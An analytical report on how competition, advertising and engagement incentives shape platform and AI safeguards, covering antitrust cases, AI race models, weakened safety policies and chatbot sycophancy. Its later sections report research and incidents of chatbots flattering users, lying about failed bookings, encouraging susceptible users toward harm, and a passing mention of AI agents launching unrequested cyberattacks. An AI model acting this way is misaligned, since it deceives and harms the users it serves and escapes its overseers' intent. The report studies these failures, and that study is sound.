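Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026 because X had not shown an "antitrust injury", meaning the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent. According to MediaPost, she reasoned that X had alleged neither that the advertisers meant to help a rival platform corner the market nor that they tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. In her view, they had only chosen not to advertise there themselves.

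The WFA had won, but in July 2026 it settled with X and promised never to revive GARM or create a similar programme. X's appeal against the brands was still pending in early November. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has taken X's side. The brands replied that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

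The American Antitrust Institute argues that the court should ask whether the alleged boycott harmed competition, though it takes no position on the answer. If the boycott did unlawfully reduce competition, the institute says, X's lost revenue would result from that.

In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, advertising agencies that buy ad space for brands, of colluding since 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor" that cut off money to websites accused of misinformation. All three settled. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in 2025 as a condition of their merger, and Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, settled with the FTC in June 2026. A court has approved the 2026 orders.

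The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) covers WPP's media-buying business in the United States for ten years. WPP admits no wrongdoing. The order bars WPP from agreeing with other agencies to restrict business with a publisher because of its news or political commentary. It also bars WPP from directing clients' spending based on political viewpoint, including judgements about what counts as misinformation. An individual advertiser can still tell WPP to avoid any site, but WPP can't offer that client's political blacklist to another client. The order makes an exception for fraudulent content.

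These orders matter because a brand that acts alone has little influence. Suppose a stricter rule would cost a platform $60 million a year, and each of 100 brands is worth $1 million a year to it. The platform can ignore one departure, and the rule would save it money only if more than 60 brands would otherwise leave. Each brand would also prefer that the others leave, because a brand that leaves loses customers. A common standard helps solve this problem.

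The same standard also lets a few agencies decide which news sites can earn a living from ads. The FTC argues that agencies should compete over brand safety as they do over price. Its case is weaker for beheading videos than for misinformation, where people disagree about what belongs in the category. According to the WFA, GARM's members were free to ignore its standards. Brands can still leave together without an agreement when a scandal gives them all the same reason, as they did in 2017, two years before GARM existed.

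### Would subscriptions lead to stricter rules?

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compare two purely profit-driven platforms. One earns a fixed amount from advertisers for each user, so it maximises the number of users. The other charges a subscription fee, so it maximises the fee multiplied by the number of subscribers.

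The model spreads users evenly along a scale from 0 (mildest) to 1 (most extreme). People post at their own level and dislike reading anything more extreme. If a platform removes every post above a cut-off y, the people who write such posts leave. For a user at level x below the cut-off, the benefit of joining is

benefit = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Here v is the value of reading, α sets how much more extreme users enjoy posting than others do, and the last term is the annoyance caused by posts between x and y. People join a free platform if the benefit is at least zero, and a paid one if the benefit at least covers the fee. The table applies the model with v = 0.25.

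| α | Ad-funded platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Removes posts above 0.71; 71% of people join | Removes posts above 0.41; 41% join |
| 0.5 | Removes posts above 0.71; 71% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 29% join |
| 0.8 | Removes nothing; the most extreme 73% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 34% join |

In the first row, an ad-funded platform with no moderation would attract only the most extreme 47% of people. If it removes posts more extreme than 0.71, it loses the most extreme 29% of people but gains everyone milder. It stops there because stricter rules would drive out more users without attracting new ones. The subscription platform removes more because milder posts let it charge more. The mildest user would pay nothing with a cut-off of 0.71 but would pay 0.17 with a cut-off of 0.41.

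The second row shows why the ad-funded platform is more likely to moderate at all. A subscription fee keeps mild users away, and the more extreme users who remain are less bothered by each other's posts, so the subscription platform would gain too little from moderating.

When α is 0.2, the best cut-off for users as a whole is 0.61, so the ad-funded platform is too lax and the subscription platform too strict. This calculation leaves out harm to people who don't use the platform. Liu and colleagues also find that an ad-funded platform may prefer an imperfect detector even if a perfect one is free, because the detector's mistakes let some extreme users stay. A subscription platform always gains from a better detector.

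In a rough check of 103 social media platforms, only two did not moderate, and both relied on subscriptions. The ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive policies. This fits the model, but two platforms are very few, and a written policy does not show how strictly a company enforces it.

The model is weaker evidence about brand safety than it may appear, because it assumes advertisers pay the same for each user whatever the content. Its ad-funded platform therefore moderates to please users. Liu and colleagues say their results still hold if extreme content lowers the price of ads slightly, and they cite a model by Madio and Quinn (2020) in which a platform moderates only to attract advertisers. Real platforms also earn more when people stay longer. In the browser-extension experiment described earlier, hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook, so a platform could gain users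 through moderation and still sell fewer ads. The model therefore probably overstates how willing ad-funded platforms are to moderate.

### What advertisers do not see

Brands worry about public content that someone could photograph next to their ad. They can't read private messages, and they rarely learn that the next ad in the feed was a scam. They notice scams that impersonate them, though, and Meta prioritized action against those scams for a time. Harms that build slowly are even harder for a brand to notice. A teenager who watches harmless fashion videos until two in the morning is losing sleep, but a clothing company has no reason to object to any of the videos.

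Chatbots make this problem worse because their conversations are private. A company can keep ads away from sensitive chats, which protects the advertiser even if the chatbot gives bad advice.

Small advertisers also have little bargaining power. Ten thousand shops that each spend $500 a month on Facebook ads would have to leave together to match the loss of one brand that spends $5 million a month. Many small advertisers get most of their customers through the platform and could not afford to leave for even a month.

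## What market dominance and rivalry do to safeguards

Critics of Google and Facebook say that dominant companies neglect safeguards because unhappy users, like small advertisers, have nowhere else to go. Critics of AI developers say almost the opposite, that companies skimp on safeguards because being more cautious would lose them users or their technological lead to a rival. If both are right, more competition would reduce some harms and make others worse.

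### Why users stay

Economists use the term lock-in when a user would lose more by leaving a product than they would gain from the alternative. On a social network, they would mostly lose contact with other people. Suppose eleven friends use Facebook, and each values contact with each of the others at $3 a month. A safer network would be worth an extra $5 a month to each of them if they all moved. Anyone who moves alone gains $5 and loses $30, so all eleven stay on Facebook, even though they would be better off moving together.

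Google has kept its hold on users even though changing search engines takes only a few seconds. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, attributed much of that hold to defaults, the settings people get if they choose nothing. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on phones and browsers. Bing receives about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, while Google handles about 90% of all searches in the United States. Defaults don't explain all of that gap, because people who strongly prefer Google often install its own browser, Chrome.

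Google also has a data advantage. A search engine learns from what people click, and Mehta found that Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. The extra data helps most with rare searches, where a smaller company may have too few clicks to learn from.

Mehta's ruling also contains some of the best evidence that a dominant company can let its product get worse. In 2020 Google studied the effect of significantly reducing the quality of its search results and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. Mehta treated this freedom to reduce quality as a sign of monopoly power, much like the freedom to raise prices. The study was about search quality, not safety, and it doesn't show that Google deliberately made its results worse. But a company that expects to lose nothing from worse results has little commercial reason to fix a harm that users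 notice less than they notice bad results.

### What the court ordered Google to do

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. According to the Department of Justice, he also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he refused to make Google sell Chrome, or to make it sell its Android operating system if other measures failed. The final judgment followed in December and runs for six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

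Under Judge Mehta's order, Google may still pay to be the default search engine as long as the contract is not exclusive. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the order therefore does not address the central problem, since Google pays companies such as Apple and Samsung tens of billions of dollars a year. Mehta was cautious partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Lima-Strong (2025) points out in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that hardly anyone expected this technology to affect the case when the government sued in 2020.

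Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the gains from its past conduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

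Even if the government won completely, Google would not have to add any safeguards. Users would get better alternatives, but that helps only with harms that would make them switch. Sharing search data with more companies also creates a privacy risk.

### Facebook's privacy terms

The best-known argument that dominance weakened a particular safeguard is about privacy on Facebook. Facebook is free, so it can't exploit its users by charging them more. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argues that it took more of their data instead, and that this loss of privacy is equivalent to a monopolist's high price.

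Her evidence is the order of events. In 2007 there were hundreds of social networks, including MySpace and services from Google and Yahoo, and Facebook attracted users partly by promising more privacy. That November it launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites, but it backed down after users protested. In 2010 other websites were adding Facebook's new Like button, which could report a visit to Facebook even if the visitor never clicked it. Facebook again backed down from tracking people this way.

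By 2014 Facebook had sold shares to the public and passed a billion users, and most of its early rivals had gone. In June of that year it announced that it would use people's activity on other websites and apps to target ads, and this time it did not back down. It had also stopped letting users vote on changes to its privacy rules. About 670,000 people took part in the last vote, in December 2012, and 88% of them opposed the changes, which included an end to voting. The result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of its billion users had voted.

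Srinivasan's argument influenced politicians. Srinivasan later wrote that Representative David Cicilline, who led a congressional inquiry into the large platforms, had cited evidence in 2019 that Facebook was using monopoly power "to degrade" its service.

The timing fits Srinivasan's explanation, but it fits others too. Facebook sold its first shares to the public in May 2012, and its new shareholders wanted revenue to grow. Many small advertising companies with no market power also tracked people across websites, so a company doesn't need dominance to weaken privacy. Srinivasan also accuses Facebook of misleading users about what it collected. If people didn't know about the tracking, a rival with better privacy might not have drawn them away.

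Later evidence supports Srinivasan's claim that users had accepted tracking for lack of a good alternative, and counts against the explanation that they had stopped caring about privacy. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most American users refused. Meta expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. People evidently wanted more privacy when they could have it without giving up Facebook.

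### Why Meta won its case

The FTC sued Facebook in 2020, arguing that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The case depended on which products compete with each other. The FTC said that Facebook and Instagram compete only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, because these are the apps people use to keep up with friends. Meta said it also competes with TikTok and YouTube. If TikTok and YouTube belong to the same market, Meta's share is too small for a monopoly.

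In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He wrote that content from friends now takes up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. They spend most of their time on the apps watching videos, largely short ones by strangers that an AI system recommends. Boasberg also considered what people did when India banned TikTok in 2020 and when Meta's own apps failed for several hours in 2021. The FTC had tried to show Meta's power more directly as well, by pointing to the number of ads, users' low opinion of the apps and weak investment in features for friends, but it did not persuade him.

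The ruling does not refute Srinivasan. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains, Boasberg had to decide whether Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of what power it may have had when it bought the two companies. The main events Srinivasan describes took place between 2007 and 2014, before TikTok reached the United States in 2018.

A lack of rivals does not easily explain Meta's recent failures. By 2025 Meta had strong competitors for people's time, yet it was still limiting how much revenue its anti-scam team could cost it. Competition from TikTok made Meta compete harder for that time, with no obvious gain in safety. Meta filled its apps with the kind of recommended video that had made TikTok popular, and a system that predicts what each person will watch next has the weaknesses of engagement-based ranking.

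The FTC's appeal was pending in October 2026 (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Facebook users are also trying to revive a suit much closer to Srinivasan's argument. They claim that the company's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying for it (MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026). Courts have been reluctant to order breakups. US enforcers have now sought to break up large technology companies three times and failed each time, most recently over Google's advertising technology (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

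### Do the same advantages protect AI assistants?

Chatbot users can still leave fairly easily. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US military, hours after the government had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and Anthropic promoted a tool for importing saved memories from other chatbots. The one-day jump doesn't show how many people left for good. Users were also reacting to a public dispute, while most harms in private conversations stay out of public view.

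Of the advantages a company has in search, default placement probably carries over best to chatbots. An assistant that comes with the phone and can open its calendar and messages has an advantage that a better model may not overcome. Google controls Android, and in January 2026 Apple said it would use Gemini models in a new version of Siri. Mehta's order covers the Gemini app because Google could otherwise have used exclusive deals to promote its chatbot as it did its search engine.

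Data could also come to matter more, because a chatbot that remembers a user's job, health and family gives better answers than one that starts from nothing. Each month of use therefore makes leaving harder. Unlike lock-in on a social network, though, this affects each user separately, so someone who can take their saved memories to another chatbot doesn't need to persuade friends to move too.

### Spending on politics

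Companies can also weaken safeguards by influencing the law, and large ones have more to spend. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to its disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024.

Spending on elections has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

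These sums are small compared with what a law could cost. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Meta takes in $65 million in a little over two hours. Spending $65 million to oppose a rule that would cost a company $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the rule by more than 6.5 percentage points. Such lobbying, like Meta's efforts to delay rules on advertiser verification, reduces the expected penalties that might otherwise make a safeguard pay for itself.

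Anthropic's donation shows that political spending can also support regulation, and a company may have commercial reasons for this. A firm that already pays for careful testing gains if the law makes its rivals pay too. Small companies may find the same rules hard to afford, so critics often suspect large developers of wanting regulation that keeps newcomers out. They could be right about a company's motives even when the rule is a good one.

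### A model of a race

The argument that rivalry weakens safety has a precise form. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and whoever finishes first gains far more than the others. Each team has some capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so

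score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner that chose a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If it loses to a team that wins safely, it receives 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

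Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5, and both have an enmity of 0.6. If the leader chooses perfect safety, its score is −0.2. The other team can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.4, so it takes the risk.

The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.5. The other team would then have to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is exactly 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by cutting further. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster, although it could have built a perfectly safe system if it had been alone. In general,

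leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

A developer with a lead of 0.6 could have been perfectly safe, while a lead of 0.06 would have meant a 90% chance of disaster. A dominant developer is therefore safer than one with a close rival, which is the opposite of what Srinivasan concluded about Facebook.

The result changes if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, every team chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (number of teams × enmity), again capped at 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster in both situations.

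| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know how close their rivals are, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that knows it has a close rival has to cut safety more, and on average this outweighs the extra care taken by a team that knows it is far ahead.

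The model predicts worse outcomes than most real markets would produce, because it has no customers who avoid unsafe products and no government to punish anyone. Teams also choose only once, so they can't punish a rival for cutting corners or build up trust. According to the EA Forum's *AI race*, the model applies to any technology where the first to finish gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. Ordinary chatbots don't fit this description well, since several companies sell similar ones at the same time. The description fits better if developers believe that the first AI able to improve itself will leave everyone else behind.

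### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI developers' safety policies account for pressure from rivals. These policies set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what protections it must have before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

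To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Being more protective than a rival is also a weak standard if that rival is very careless.

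Other companies' policies have similar language. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted the measures in its framework might depend on whether others did too.

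The companies' reasoning has some merit. If a system that can help design a weapon is already available to everyone, withholding a second one prevents little extra harm. But the argument is weaker when each new system makes misuse easier or reaches different people. It also gives every developer a reason to look for a competitor with weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

Companies have weakened some promises even though no particular rival had released a dangerous system. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks as possible sources of severe harm, leaving the company to address it through usage rules and other measures. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but the company dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science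 officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish more information about risks, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant.

This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry weakens safeguards, because a company gave competition as its reason for weakening a promise. However, the developers involved earned little or nothing from advertising at the time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

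### Anthropic delays a training run

Nine months after loosening its pledge, Anthropic slowed down alone, at least a little. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom".

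In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he wants. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment.

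Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay has given up half of it. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), when new shareholders might have preferred faster progress.

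The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model it starts in January can benefit from six more weeks of work.

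The same essay announced an experiment that may slow progress more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait the 60 days in the paper's title.

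These forecasts are uncertain, and they leave out what Anthropic meant to gain. If it uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, the benefit has little to do with when dangerous abilities arrive. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the company has gained or given up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished another large training run and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception.

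Critics also dispute whether Anthropic should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and had told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Amodei answers that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "a cool dynamic" but objects that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race faster. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the field.

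Anthropic's behaviour fits the race model reasonably well. A leader can take some safety precautions as long as it stays ahead, and Anthropic gave up weeks of a lead that it measures in months. Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, which amounts to high enmity towards one set of rivals. He wants the government to help companies slow down together. Without that help, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break the same competition laws that enforcers have used against Google.

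### When each pressure is stronger

Both claims depend on how easily users can leave. The easier it is, the more users a company loses by neglecting a harm they dislike or by adding a safeguard they dislike, so competition pushes companies toward what users already want.

In this invented example, a company has 100 million users, each worth $20 a year. If the company is dominant, only 10% of them are free to leave, compared with 80% in a competitive market. One safeguard limits tracking and costs $30 million a year in lost ad revenue. Of the users free to leave, 6% would go if the company kept tracking them, and 2% would go if the limit inconvenienced them. The other safeguard restricts late-night use. It also costs $30 million but avoids $50 million in expected penalties. Only 1% of the users free to leave would go if the company didn't add this restriction, while 5% would switch to a rival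 without one if it did.

| Safeguard | Yearly gain or loss if dominant | Yearly gain or loss if competing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on tracking | −$22 million | +$34 million |
| Restriction on late-night use | +$12 million | −$44 million |

The dominant company adopts only the late-night restriction, while the competing company adopts only the limit on tracking. More competition would therefore improve privacy in this case but worsen late-night use. It would do little about a scam ad that most users never notice, because few people would leave over the ad or its removal.

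Rivalry tends to weaken safeguards against a disaster because customers can't easily judge how well a developer protects its model's weights, and most of the people at risk are not its customers. A developer with a large lead has time to be careful, but may not use it.

A large company usually sells more than one product, so it can face both pressures at once. Google had a monopoly in search when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and threatened to draw its users away. Two months later, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up the reviews that check whether they are fair and ethical. Google had held similar chatbots back for years, partly because it worried about safety and its reputation, and it could wait because it had no serious rival.

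## Chatbots trained to please and retain users

Competition for users can affect how a chatbot answers as well as when a company releases it. Because a chatbot writes its own replies, rather than ranking other people's posts as a feed does, its maker can train it to write whatever users rate highly or come back for. One likely result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

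### How approval becomes a reward

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. The company first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Staff choose how much weight each signal gets.

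Users show their approval by clicking a thumbs-up or by choosing between two answers. Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If preference is the only reward and training runs its full course, a standard formula gives

new odds of flattery = old odds of flattery × (odds that people prefer it)^(1/β)

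Here β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), so a model that used to flatter in 10% of its answers would do so in about 86%. Other reward signals can limit this tendency if they have enough weight.

Usage can also influence design through A/B tests, much as it did at Facebook. A company that trains several versions and launches the one people return to most is selecting for whatever brings them back, even if no reward signal measures how often they return.

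### What a model can learn from ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' ratings are the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other AI models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

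| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encouragement | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it at first | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
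| A user asks about a divisive political subject | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then assumed that only 2% of the users struggling with temptation would reward encouragement. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by cues in their background information.

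Suppose harmful encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 40 percentage points among the susceptible 2% of users and lowers it by 40 points among everyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 38.4 points on average, but one that encouraged only the 2% would gain 0.8 points. Training would therefore favour the model that picks out susceptible users, even though they are such a small group. On a company's dashboard, the change would look like a small improvement in satisfaction.

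Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models. When the chatbot was made to write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

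No real people took part, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harm, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does. The researchers did find similar results with larger models from Google, and they argued that the risk arises even if only a small minority of real users reward bad advice. Five months after their paper appeared, OpenAI released a model that it had trained partly on real users' ratings.

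### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had begun tracking users' habits closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was "controversial at the time" because some colleagues did not see why it mattered how many people used a product. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed Turley and more than 40 other current and former OpenAI employees. They write that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

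For that month's update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the weight on thumbs-up is more than half the weight on the main signal, the flattering answer earns the higher total reward on average, and training makes flattery more common even though it scores lower on the main signal.

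Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in A/B tests preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI confirmed that the test users seemed to like the model but did not publish the results. The company says such tests measure "usage patterns," among other things.

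Before a launch, OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to the model, which it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had seemed off to them. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's managers had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. The company wrote that they launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

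OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and users began complaining at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

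That earlier version, from March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Engagement therefore doesn't explain everything the company did.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account three days later, it admitted that its launch process included no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour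 or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI made two mistakes. Giving too much weight to thumbs-up ratings was a technical error, which a charity could have made just as easily. The launch decision is better evidence of commercial pressure, because managers had a warning and gave more weight to measures of popularity. They may have sincerely believed that a model people came back to was more useful, but a company that makes decisions this way will tend to overlook any harm that users enjoy.

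### Do people prefer a flattering chatbot?

People in the A/B test liked the updated model, but many other users ridiculed it within days. An experiment published in *Science* in March 2026 helps to explain these contradictory reactions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

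One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions they were asked about, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature.

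These rates leave out answers that took no clear position. On general requests for advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 questions, or 29%. Cheng and colleagues report that the models also approve far more often than people under other ways of counting. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Companies have since released several newer generations, so the percentages describe the chatbots of 2025.

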